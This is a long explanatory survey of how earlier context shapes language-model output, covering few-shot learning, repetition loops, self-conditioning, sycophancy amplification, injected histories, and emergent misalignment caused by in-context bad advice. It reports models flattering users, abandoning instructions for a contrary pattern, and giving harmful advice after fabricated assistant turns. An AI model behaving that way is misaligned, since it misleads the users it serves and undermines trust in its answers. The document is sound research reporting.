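# In-context consistency effects in language models: few-shot learning, repetition loops, error amplification and sycophancy amplification

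## How earlier text shapes what a model writes next

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these probabilities to write answers one word at a time, adding each word to the text used to predict the next. All the text a model reads before producing its next word is called the *context*, which includes instructions, user messages, documents and the model's own earlier output. The presence of a behaviour in the context often makes that behaviour more likely later, which is called an *in-context consistency effect*. For example, a model tends to handle a new case in the same way as the worked examples before it, and it tends to give another wrong answer after a run of wrong ones.

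### One token at a time

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four words. Given the text "So long and thanks for", the model computes a raw score, or logit, of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program then picks a word by some rule. If it picks "all", it appends "all" to the text and runs the model again on the longer string, where the probability of "the" is now 0.77. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

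A model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, stay fixed while it writes, and only the context grows. During training, the model predicts each word from the true preceding words, even where it would have guessed them wrong, but in use the preceding words include its own guesses.

The rule for picking a token strongly affects how varied the output is. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, here "all", and Jurafsky and Martin warn that the resulting text is generic and often repetitive. *Sampling* instead draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. *Temperature* controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

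*Entropy* measures this spread. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all tokens, which is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 2 bits when four tokens share it equally. The toy example has an entropy of about 1.75 bits at temperature 1 and 0.3 bits at temperature 0.1. Context can also lower entropy. If the earlier text makes one continuation nearly certain, sampling at an ordinary temperature will pick it almost every time, much as greedy decoding would.

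### A chat is one long text

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes how software joins the messages into one string, with a marker at the start of each message, or *turn*, to show whether it belongs to the user or the assistant. A model learns these markers in its later training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the other's. If the software omits the last marker, which opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

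Software fills in the assistant turns in a context, usually by copying in the model's real replies. But whoever builds the context can also insert a reply the model never gave, or write the first few characters of a reply and let the model finish it. Developers use the second method to get answers in a fixed format, and researchers use both. An *injected history* is a set of earlier assistant turns that an experimenter has written or altered and that the model receives as its own.

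### The effect defined

Take a question x, a behaviour b, and some earlier text c in which b occurs. Let c₀ be a *clean history*, a context of the same form and length in which b does not occur. The size of the in-context consistency effect is then

P(b | x, c) − P(b | x, c₀),

the probability of the behaviour given the question and the text that contains it, minus its probability given the same question and the clean history. There is an effect if the difference is above zero.

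Suppose x is an addition problem and b is a wrong answer. The context c holds twenty earlier sums, ten of them with wrong answers, and c₀ holds the same twenty sums, all correct. If the model gets x wrong 12% of the time after c and 3% of the time after c₀, the effect is 9 percentage points. Researchers often prefer to compare *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability, because a 9-point difference is a bigger change near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 3% to 12% adds about 1.5 to the natural log-odds, while going from 50% to 59% adds less than 0.4.

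Experimenters can read the probability of a one-token behaviour directly from the model's output. To measure longer behaviours, such as giving a wrong proof or a flattering reply, they usually collect many answers and count how many show the behaviour.

Most of the research has focused on four effects of this form. *Few-shot learning* is performing a task from a handful of examples, with no change to the weights. A *repetition loop* is output that keeps cycling through the same text or the same steps. The steps can be actions, as in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies small models that operate software tools and repeat the call that has just failed. *Self-conditioning* is a rise in a model's error rate caused by its own earlier errors. *Sycophancy amplification* is an increase in sycophancy caused by what has built up in the conversation. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering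 the user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else.

| Effect | Already in the context | More likely next | Welcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learning | Three film reviews, each with the label "positive" or "negative" after it | A label in the same style after the fourth review | Yes; the user supplied the examples for this purpose |
| Repetition loop | One sentence, several times over | The same sentence again | In the refrain of a song, hardly ever elsewhere |
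| Self-conditioning | Wrong totals in the model's earlier answers | Another wrong total | No |
| Sycophancy amplification | Several turns in which the assistant sided with the user | Siding with the user on the next claim, true or false | Only where the user happens to be right |

### Lookalikes

A transcript in which errors pile up towards the end, or the assistant agrees with everything, does not by itself establish an in-context consistency effect, because at least three other things produce similar transcripts.

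Models get worse as their contexts grow, largely regardless of what the contexts contain. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and put filler between the facts and the question. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when the filler was blank space, and when they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The size of the drop varies widely among newer models. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored 26 models on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and again on contexts of up to a million. The average score fell by 24.3%, with Claude Opus 4.6 losing 8.5% and GLM-4.7 (without reasoning) losing 60.5%. A model that makes more errors at turn 100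 than at turn 5 may therefore be doing so only because its context is longer.

A shared cause of errors is harder to spot. Suppose half of a set of transcripts come from a model that gets 5% of its answers wrong and half from a model that gets 40% wrong, with each error independent of the one before. Across the set, an answer is wrong 36% of the time after a wrong answer and 19% of the time after a right one. An earlier mistake makes it more likely that the transcript came from the weaker model, but it doesn't cause later mistakes.

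Economists face this puzzle when they study unemployment, because people who have been unemployed before are more likely to be unemployed again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, explained it with urns of red and black balls, where drawing red means that the event happens. If people hold urns with different mixtures and put each ball back, past reds predict future reds only because someone who has drawn more reds probably has an urn with more red balls. Heckman calls this spurious state dependence. If everyone starts with the same mixture and each red draw adds more red balls to that person's urn, past draws change the chance of later reds, which is true state dependence. If someone instead swaps some of the balls at random between draws, regardless of the last draw, past draws still predict later ones without affecting them, but the prediction weakens over time.

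A language model's errors can easily cluster even when one error doesn't cause the next. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that failures concentrate on a small set of inputs, so a conversation that includes several of those inputs in a row will contain a cluster of errors. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) treats runs of failures as the result of an unobserved condition that drifts from task to task. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) estimates that when an agent takes one step off the usual path to a solution, the chance that its next step is also off the path rises by 22.7 percentage points. The first step may well make the second more likely. But the runs strayed by chance rather than through an experimenter's intervention, and a run that had reached a harder part of the task would show the same pattern.

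A model may also be inclined to agree with users from the first message, because the last stage of training commonly rewards the kind of answer that people prefer. Such a model could agree thirty times in a row without any amplification. To test for amplification, its behaviour has to be compared with what it does when the conversation is absent or different. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked models for personal advice with no prior conversation, with a real participant's two weeks of chats, and with a synthetic conversation that belonged to no participant. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the real chats and 15% more agreeable with the synthetic ones, so its agreeableness depends partly on context. This may not be a consistency effect, because the experiment varied whose conversation the context held and was not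 designed to vary how much agreement it contained.

### Rewriting the history

Injected history removes most of this ambiguity, because the experimenter decides what the earlier turns contain. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at a fixed later turn.

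Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy declines with length, and declines further when errors are injected into the model's history. When every earlier answer is correct, any drop between turn 1 and turn 100 is due to length. When the researchers raise the share of wrong answers and still measure accuracy at turn 100, any further drop must come from the errors. A common cause cannot explain that drop, because the same model faces the same task in each condition and the researchers inserted the errors. A fixed disposition would lower accuracy equally in all conditions, so it would not affect the difference between them.

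In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B keep a ledger in which each line begins with a counter that goes up by one. Without intervention, the model made no counter mistakes in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one past value, the wrong count persisted in all 20 runs, and a reminder of the true count before each later message corrected all 20 within two steps. This clearly demonstrates that earlier output governs later output. But a model that adds one to a wrong number carries an error forward without making a new one, and self-conditioning is a claim about new errors. Sinha and colleagues separate the two kinds of error by scoring only the update from one turn to the next, whether or not the starting total was right.

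The clean history has to match in form as well as length. Serval also tried placing a block of irrelevant text before each step. This made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100, but the counter went wrong in every run, although no one had tampered with it. Formatting can also interfere with an experiment. In *Feedback That Backfires*, an early version of the prompt showed the reply format as a short dialogue with speaker labels. Models copied the label "you:" into their replies, and the software rejected those replies. The rate of copying varied across the conditions being compared, and the mistake wasted a full run of the experiment.

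Researchers can also remove the assistant's words from a real conversation. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced each earlier assistant turn with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write its final answer again. In a controlled set of 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rose by 0.068 when "Acknowledged" was repeated to match each original turn's word count, so the shorter history did not cause the gain.

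If researchers pick conversations because they went badly, a second attempt will tend to go better even without an edit. Results can also vary between runs at a temperature of zero. When Li and colleagues ran 60 edits three times each at that setting, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time. To check for both effects, they also reran 40 conversations with the history unchanged. The edited versions still did better than these reruns, by 0.358.

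Replacing the assistant's earlier turns with "Acknowledged" only roughly approximates a clean history, because it removes the assistant's good work along with its mistakes. On coding tasks, the replacement lowered scores by 0.133 on average, presumably because the earlier turns contained usable drafts. Keeping the user's messages fixed is also a limitation, since real users react to what an assistant tells them and the measurement misses any effect of those reactions. The main objection to injected history is that a model may recognise that it did not write the inserted turns and respond differently for that reason. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues consider this possibility a substantial confound for some studies of this type.

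## Few-shot learning from examples

Few-shot learning is the in-context consistency effect that people use on purpose. The user puts worked examples, called *demonstrations* or *shots*, into the context. Before 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means changing its weights by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested how far a handful of examples in the context could replace fine-tuning.

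"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one example added (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that GPT-3 had to answer from memory, its accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot result was the highest at the time for a model answering from memory, including fine-tuned models. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, the scores were 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 out of 100. Larger versions of GPT-3 generally gained more from examples than smaller ones did, although some tasks remained hard at every size.

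Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Much of the later research has tried to answer this question.

### What the examples could be teaching

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a few-shot prompt. The first line pairs the film review "Subpar acting" with the label "Negative", the second pairs "Beautiful film" with "Positive", and the third contains "Amazing" with the label left blank. The model's answer is whichever of the two labels it gives the higher probability.

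The two demonstrations could help by showing where the answer goes, that it is one of two words, and that the inputs are film reviews. They could also help by showing the rule that praise gets one word and criticism the other. Researchers separate the effect of the rule from the other effects by changing only the labels in the prompt.

| Labels in the examples | "Subpar acting" | "Beautiful film" | Rule that the examples support |
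|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Negative | Positive | The usual one |
| Random | Drawn by lot | Drawn by lot | None |
| Flipped | Positive | Negative | The reverse of the usual one |
| Unrelated words | foo | bar | The usual one, in new words |
| All the same | Positive | Positive | Always answer "Positive" |

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on prompts containing 16 demonstrations with either correct or random labels. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but only six of these for the two largest models. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

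Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with sentences from unrelated text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Scores fell by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the labels and the model had to produce the label. Demonstrations without labels were about as useful as no demonstrations, or worse. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a Mistral model that had to detect illicit promotion online also did worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with none.

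Min and colleagues concluded that a model has mostly learned the rule already, and that it uses the examples to identify the kind of input and the possible answers. There were large exceptions to their averages, however. Random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences. Labels that were always wrong lowered the same model's score by nearly 10 points across classification tasks.

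### Flipped labels

A year later, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reported that large models do follow the labels. They gave each model 16 examples per class and flipped a growing share of the labels, but still scored the answers against the true labels. When every label in a two-class task is flipped, a model that ignores the labels keeps its accuracy, and one that follows them falls below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer more than three times out of four. The accuracy of small models hardly changed, and GPT-3's fell only to about the level of guessing.

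The two results are compatible, partly because random and flipped labels provide different evidence. On a task with two possible labels, random labels are right about half the time, so they support neither the usual rule nor its reverse, and a model that falls back on what it learned in training will still answer well. When every label is flipped, the examples all support the reverse rule. The experiment by Wei and colleagues includes random labels as its midpoint, where half the labels are flipped.

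Model size is the other part of the explanation. Most of the models Min and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights or fewer. The exception was GPT-3, which Wei and colleagues group with the small models because it never adopted the reverse rule.

Later training also affects how models learn from examples. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models before and after *instruction tuning*, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. When all labels were flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but the tuned versions never did worse than guessing. The tuned versions were better, though, at learning labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest model. Instruction tuning seems to make a model better at learning new labels but more likely to keep using the ordinary meanings of familiar ones.

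### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) explains these findings by splitting few-shot learning into two abilities. *Task recognition* means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and the set of labels, then applying what the model learned in training. It doesn't depend on which label goes with which input. *Task learning* means picking up a new rule from the input-label pairs.

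They measured task recognition with random labels. To measure task learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, which they reassigned for every question so that the model could not know their meaning in advance. They ran both tests on 16 datasets with models from 350 million to 175 billion weights.

Even the smallest models showed task recognition. With eight randomly labelled examples, a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights beat chance by about 10 points, but more examples or a larger model hardly improved this score. Task learning was weak in small models and rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary symbols as labels as with the correct natural labels.

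GPT-3 could therefore learn a new symbol for "negative", although Wei and colleagues could not get it to use "positive" to mean "negative". Overriding a word's meaning is apparently harder than learning a label that has none. Pan and colleagues caution that a model might handle new symbols by mapping them back to a concept from its training, which would be an advanced kind of recognition rather than learning.

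The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that they compete during a model's initial training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse few-shot performance.

Recent results from small open models are less clear-cut. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film-review sentences correctly after eight correct examples and 47.4% after eight flipped ones. Its accuracy would have stayed above 90% if it had ignored the labels and fallen below 10% if it had fully adopted the reverse rule, so it did neither. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip their labels. Part of the evidence is that none of their answers was both correct and in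 line with the flipped labels, but this would be true of any model because no answer can be both.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found, by contrast, that on tasks that require understanding a given text, all the models tested learned flipped labels to some extent, including some with just over a billion parameters. The size threshold reported in 2023 therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

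High accuracy with correct labels doesn't show how much a model learns from its examples. If the examples resemble the test case, a program could find the most similar ones and copy their majority label without using a language model. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations* (2026) uses this method as a baseline and still describes what models learn from examples as unclear.

### Order, frequency and the latest example

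The order of the examples contains no information about the rule, so a model that learned only the rule would ignore it. But when Zhao and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 the same four film-review examples in different orders, its accuracy ranged from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%.

They traced much of this variation to two biases. GPT-3 tended to predict the label that appeared most often in the examples (*majority label bias*) and the label that appeared most recently (*recency bias*). Recency bias could outweigh majority label bias, as when the model saw three positive examples followed by one negative and labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

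The same biases appeared when the model had to recall facts. With four examples in the prompt, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although only 24.7% should have. It overused the first example's answer by 8.5 percentage points and the fourth's by 16.1. This in-context consistency effect doesn't help the user, because the answer to one factual question doesn't indicate the answer to the next.

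Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called *contextual calibration*. They replaced the test review with "N/A", which should make both labels equally likely, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%. The correction divides each label's probability by that label's probability for "N/A". Suppose a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". Dividing 0.60 by 0.618 gives 0.97, and dividing 0.40 by 0.382 gives 1.05, so the answer changes to "Negative". Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

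Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples and found large differences in accuracy even after calibration. Adding more examples did not reliably reduce these differences. Larger models varied less on some tasks. For film-review sentences, the standard deviation in accuracy across prompts fell from 10.7 points in the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 to 0.6 in the largest GPT-3. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, it was still 7.3 points in the largest model.

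Good orders also failed to carry over between models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with one version of GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next smaller version. *Order Matters* (2025) still reports that order has a significant effect and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

A single example can mislead in the same way. Zhao and colleagues saw accuracy on a topic-classification task fall from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, and attributed such drops to the model repeating that example's label. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones* (2026) tested five newer open models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four did best in most cases when their only example had the label for "yes, it follows".

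The extreme case is a prompt in which every label is the same. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six base models (models without instruction tuning) with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. The models were given eight short descriptions of animals, all labeled "cat", and then asked about descriptions of dogs. They got at most 12% right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. Putting one correct "dog" example last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but putting it first had no effect.

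Answering "cat" every time is arguably a sensible response to eight examples that all have that label. Liu therefore also labeled the examples arbitrarily with five nonsense words, so that no single answer stood out and there was no rule to learn. The models still put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". This fits Min and colleagues' earlier finding that models take the set of possible answers from the examples, even when they take nothing else.

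It is uncertain how far this applies to chatbots. When Liu put the prompts into the chat format of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gap between balanced and uniform labels shrank to 18 points, and another chat model showed the reverse pattern.

### Hundreds of examples

GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens at once, which limited it to about a hundred short examples. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could read up to a million. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) used this longer context to give models many more examples that included images. On 9 of 10 datasets, Gemini's score rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of examples. GPT-4o also improved on most datasets, but less steadily.

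Providing many examples may also change how models respond to flipped labels. Agarwal and colleagues studied prompts with hundreds of text examples in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). Liu cites their work as evidence that many examples can overcome a model's biases, whereas Krishna Kumar cites it as evidence that smaller models struggle to override the meanings of labels even with that many examples.

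In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) reused the flipped-label task from that work, testing mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 examples. The model learned the flipped labels, but it needed far more examples to do so than to adopt a personality from sample answers. In the personality tests, its behaviour changed slowly at first as examples were added, then quickly, and then levelled off. If flipped labels follow a similar curve, a test with eight examples, such as Krishna Kumar's, could easily stop before the rapid change, and a model that learns slowly would appear unable to learn.

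For some purposes, strong models no longer need examples. Developers used to include worked solutions in prompts to show a model how to reason step by step. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that these solutions no longer improved the reasoning of recent strong models, which tended to ignore what the solutions said. The solutions mainly showed the models how to format their answers.

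### False demonstrations

Few-shot learning becomes harmful when the examples are wrong and the model copies them. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied this with 14 classification datasets and up to 40 examples per prompt. They compared correct labels with labels that were consistently swapped, so that all the sports stories might be labeled "business". GPT-J's average accuracy was 65.5% after correct examples and 37.4% after false ones.

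GPT-J was copying the errors rather than just being confused by them. On datasets with more than two classes, it chose the specific wrong label that the examples pointed to about twice as often after 40 false examples as with none. Random labels lowered accuracy by 15 points, about half as much as consistently false ones. This drop is larger than the 0 to 5 points that Min and colleagues reported, but they used fewer examples, and they also found GPT-J unusually sensitive to wrong labels in classification.

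Halawi and colleagues then looked for where in the model the false labels take effect. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts the numbers that represent every token. A method called the *logit lens* gets a provisional answer from an earlier layer by applying the model's final step to it. In GPT-J, on all but two datasets, provisional answers were about equally accurate after correct and false examples until their accuracy diverged between layers 13 and 14. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct examples and fall with false ones. Skipping every layer after the sixteenth raised accuracy after false examples to 47.7% and lowered accuracy after correct ones by only 1.5 points.

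Most of the damage came from *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Halawi and colleagues identified five heads that attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and made those labels more likely. They call these *false induction heads*, after the induction heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing the five heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false examples on average, and barely lowered accuracy after correct examples. Removing five random heads had little effect on the gap. Most of the gap remained without the false induction heads, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

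Halawi and colleagues tested whether the model was imitating an error or had simply learned that "positive" means "negative" in this prompt. They changed the labels of a film-review task to "A" and "B", which have no correct meaning to override. When the labels were the real words, the middle layers gave better-than-chance answers despite the false examples, but they did not with "A" and "B". The ordinary meaning of the labels was therefore still influencing the middle layers, so a new definition alone cannot explain the result.

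Liu found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B. With eight "cat" labels, the provisional answers to the dog questions were almost all correct at layers 9 to 11 and all wrong by layer 14. But this measurement used only dog questions, so a general bias towards "dog" in the middle layers would produce the same figures. Accuracy also fell to 49% in the later layers when the labels were balanced, so the uniform labels explain only part of the decline. Liu's experiment on Pythia-1B provides stronger evidence. Copying the output of three attention layers from a run with correct labels into a run with uniform ones raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the run with correct labels.

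Removing attention heads is a risky remedy because few-shot learning depends on similar heads. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) disabled three or more induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The share of pattern-following sequences that the model recognised fell by 53% to 77%, even with ten correct examples in the prompt.

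## When examples override instructions, opinions and character

The examples in a few-shot prompt normally agree with the instruction, so a model can follow both. An injected history can make them conflict, with the user asking for one behaviour and the assistant's earlier turns showing another. Camassa and Shiller (2026) built conversations like this in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* to find out how many contrary turns it takes before a model abandons its instruction.

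### An instruction against a pattern

In the simplest version, the user asks the assistant to answer every question with "USA". The injected history then contains between 1 and 50 factual questions, each answered "EU". The user asks one more question, and the model generates the answer itself. "USA" counts as following the instruction and "EU" as following the pattern. Camassa and Shiller tested 13 models, using 35 sets of questions at each of 12 history lengths.

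Five of the instructions asked for a fixed word or sentence. Eight others set a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier translations were into French, or writing JavaScript when the earlier code was in Python. Averaged over all models and history lengths, models followed the fixed-output instructions 27% of the time and the task instructions 43% of the time.

The models differed widely. With fixed outputs, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time and Qwen3 235B 1% of the time. Four models, including GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off, dropped to 50% or lower after a single contrary turn, whereas Llama 3.3 was still at 95% after fifty. Camassa and Shiller leave Llama's result as an open question. General ability does not explain it, because neither of the two benchmarks they checked predicted how well a model would keep following the instruction.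 On the tasks, even Llama 3.3 had fallen to 50% or lower by 22 turns.

Some of the decline over 50 turns may be due to the length of the conversation rather than the examples. The experiment had no clean history for comparison, and an instruction may have less influence as more text comes after it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) discusses this as a possible reason why models gradually abandon a role a user assigned them. But one short exchange adds little text, so length can't explain why some models switched after a single turn.

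Eleven of the 13 models did better on tasks than on fixed outputs. Unlike fixed outputs, tasks require the model to read the question and give answers that vary from turn to turn. To separate these two differences, Camassa and Shiller gave three of the models two more kinds of instruction. One was to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", after a history in which every answer was "economics". The other was to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random animal, after a history of sentences about geography, or the reverse.

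| Instruction | Must read the question | Answers vary | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a fixed answer | No | No | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question in one word | Yes | Hardly | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about animals or geography | No | Yes | 40–42% | 79–94% | 51–73% |
| Carry out a task | Yes | Yes | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Varied answers made a large difference for Gemma and GPT-5.2, while reading the question made a small one. Camassa and Shiller suggest that a history in which every answer is the same word gives the model's copying mechanism an unusually clear pattern to continue. But the varied answers were also much longer, so length could explain part of the gain. Llama 3.3, by contrast, did worst when its answers varied. If variety does help most models, tests with one-word answers exaggerate how easily those models would abandon an instruction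 in ordinary use.

### Trained preferences, reasoning and self-prediction

Compliance also depends on what the instruction asks for. When asked to say "I love being helpful" after a history of "I hate being helpful", models complied 32% of the time. When Camassa and Shiller swapped the two sentences, the rate was 18%. Likewise, models followed instructions to say that the earth is round more often (33%) than instructions to say that it is flat (23%).

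A few models account for most of this gap. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the fixed-output instructions 87% of the time when they matched its trained values or the facts, and 6% of the time when they did not. The 6% is weak evidence of copying, because the injected history in those trials contained the statements that the model's training favours, so both worked against the instruction. The gap also shrank to 1 point when Opus 4.6 had to write full replies that expressed a liking or a dislike for being helpful. On the same task, Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express dislike 51 points more often than the instruction to express liking.

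Later training can help models keep following instructions for longer when examples conflict with them. The developer of OLMo 3.1 32B publishes versions of the model from several stages of training. The version trained only to imitate sample answers followed task instructions 4% of the time. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised this to 22%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning brought no further improvement.

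Reasoning before answering helped more. It raised GPT-5.2's rate from 17% to 64% on fixed outputs and from 57% to 92% on tasks. (Elsewhere in the study, GPT-5.2's fixed-output baseline is 10%.) Hermes-4 70B went from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% on tasks. Camassa and Shiller tested only these two models with and without reasoning, and neither became fully reliable.

They also asked models, just before the last question, to predict whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time. Always predicting the pattern would have been right about 73% of the time, because models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials. In most of the errors, a model predicted that it would follow the pattern but then followed the instruction. Llama 3.3, for example, predicted that it would follow the instruction in 13.8% of trials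 and did so in 93.1%. Making a prediction also changed how some models behaved. GPT-5.2's rate of following the instruction rose from 10% to 33%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 41% to 14%.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Saying "EU" is a narrow behaviour, and the model can copy the word from the context. But examples can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. In *emergent misalignment*, for instance, a model that has picked up one bad behaviour, such as giving reckless financial advice, starts to give harmful or hostile answers on other subjects. Researchers first found this after fine-tuning, but examples in the context can also cause it.

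Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, investigated which features of the context are responsible. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad advice about either money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 test questions. In two versions of the test, the same advice appeared either as the assistant's answers to earlier questions or as extracts from documents. A second model judged whether each new answer was misaligned, and human raters who did not know which version they were reading confirmed the main results.

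When the advice came from documents, fewer than 1% of the answers were misaligned. When it came from the assistant, the rate was 30 percentage points higher for financial advice and 32 points higher for sports. Some of the test questions were about money or danger, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 35 that were about neither. With financial advice, 28.6% of the answers to those questions were misaligned when the advice came from the assistant, and 1.1% when it came from documents.

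Word copying cannot explain this difference, because both versions contain the same harmful words. The question-and-answer layout alone cannot explain it either, because it had no effect when a label presented the pairs as bad examples or as somebody else's case. A log of assistant answers, with no request to continue it, led to misaligned answers only 3.9% of the time. When the prompt asked the model to carry on in the same style, the rate rose to 52.3% for the log and from 0% to 68.0% for the documents. Those increases are partly instruction-following, since the user had asked for an imitation. But the original examples came with no such request. They ended with a space for the assistant's next answer, and Gemini continued the pattern.

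Gemini was unusually susceptible. With financial advice, Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 10.9 points between the two versions, while several other leading models showed none. False but harmless beliefs also spread less than bad advice, with a gap of 16.4 points in Gemini.

### Opinions after reading and debate

Documents had almost no effect on Gemini's behaviour in that experiment, but they were short. Reading more text can change the opinions a model expresses. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after the models read about a subject, researched it online, or debated it with another model.

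The reading consisted of works by political and historical figures, half of them conservative and half progressive, cut off at 80,000 words. The researchers placed each text in the context and asked the model to summarise it, which did not change the weights. The questions covered whether the model supported or opposed 51 policies, such as stricter gun control. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, incorrectly describes Grok 4 as having been trained on the conservative texts.

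In the debates, Geng and colleagues had pairs of models from different developers discuss moral dilemmas and requests that one model had been willing to answer and the other had refused. They also measured actions. In one test, the model works at a border checkpoint and must use a software tool to approve or deny a traveller whose documents are missing. Another model then judged which opinion the action implied.

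| Model | Stated views changed by debate | Actions changed by debate | Stated views changed by reading | Actions changed by reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
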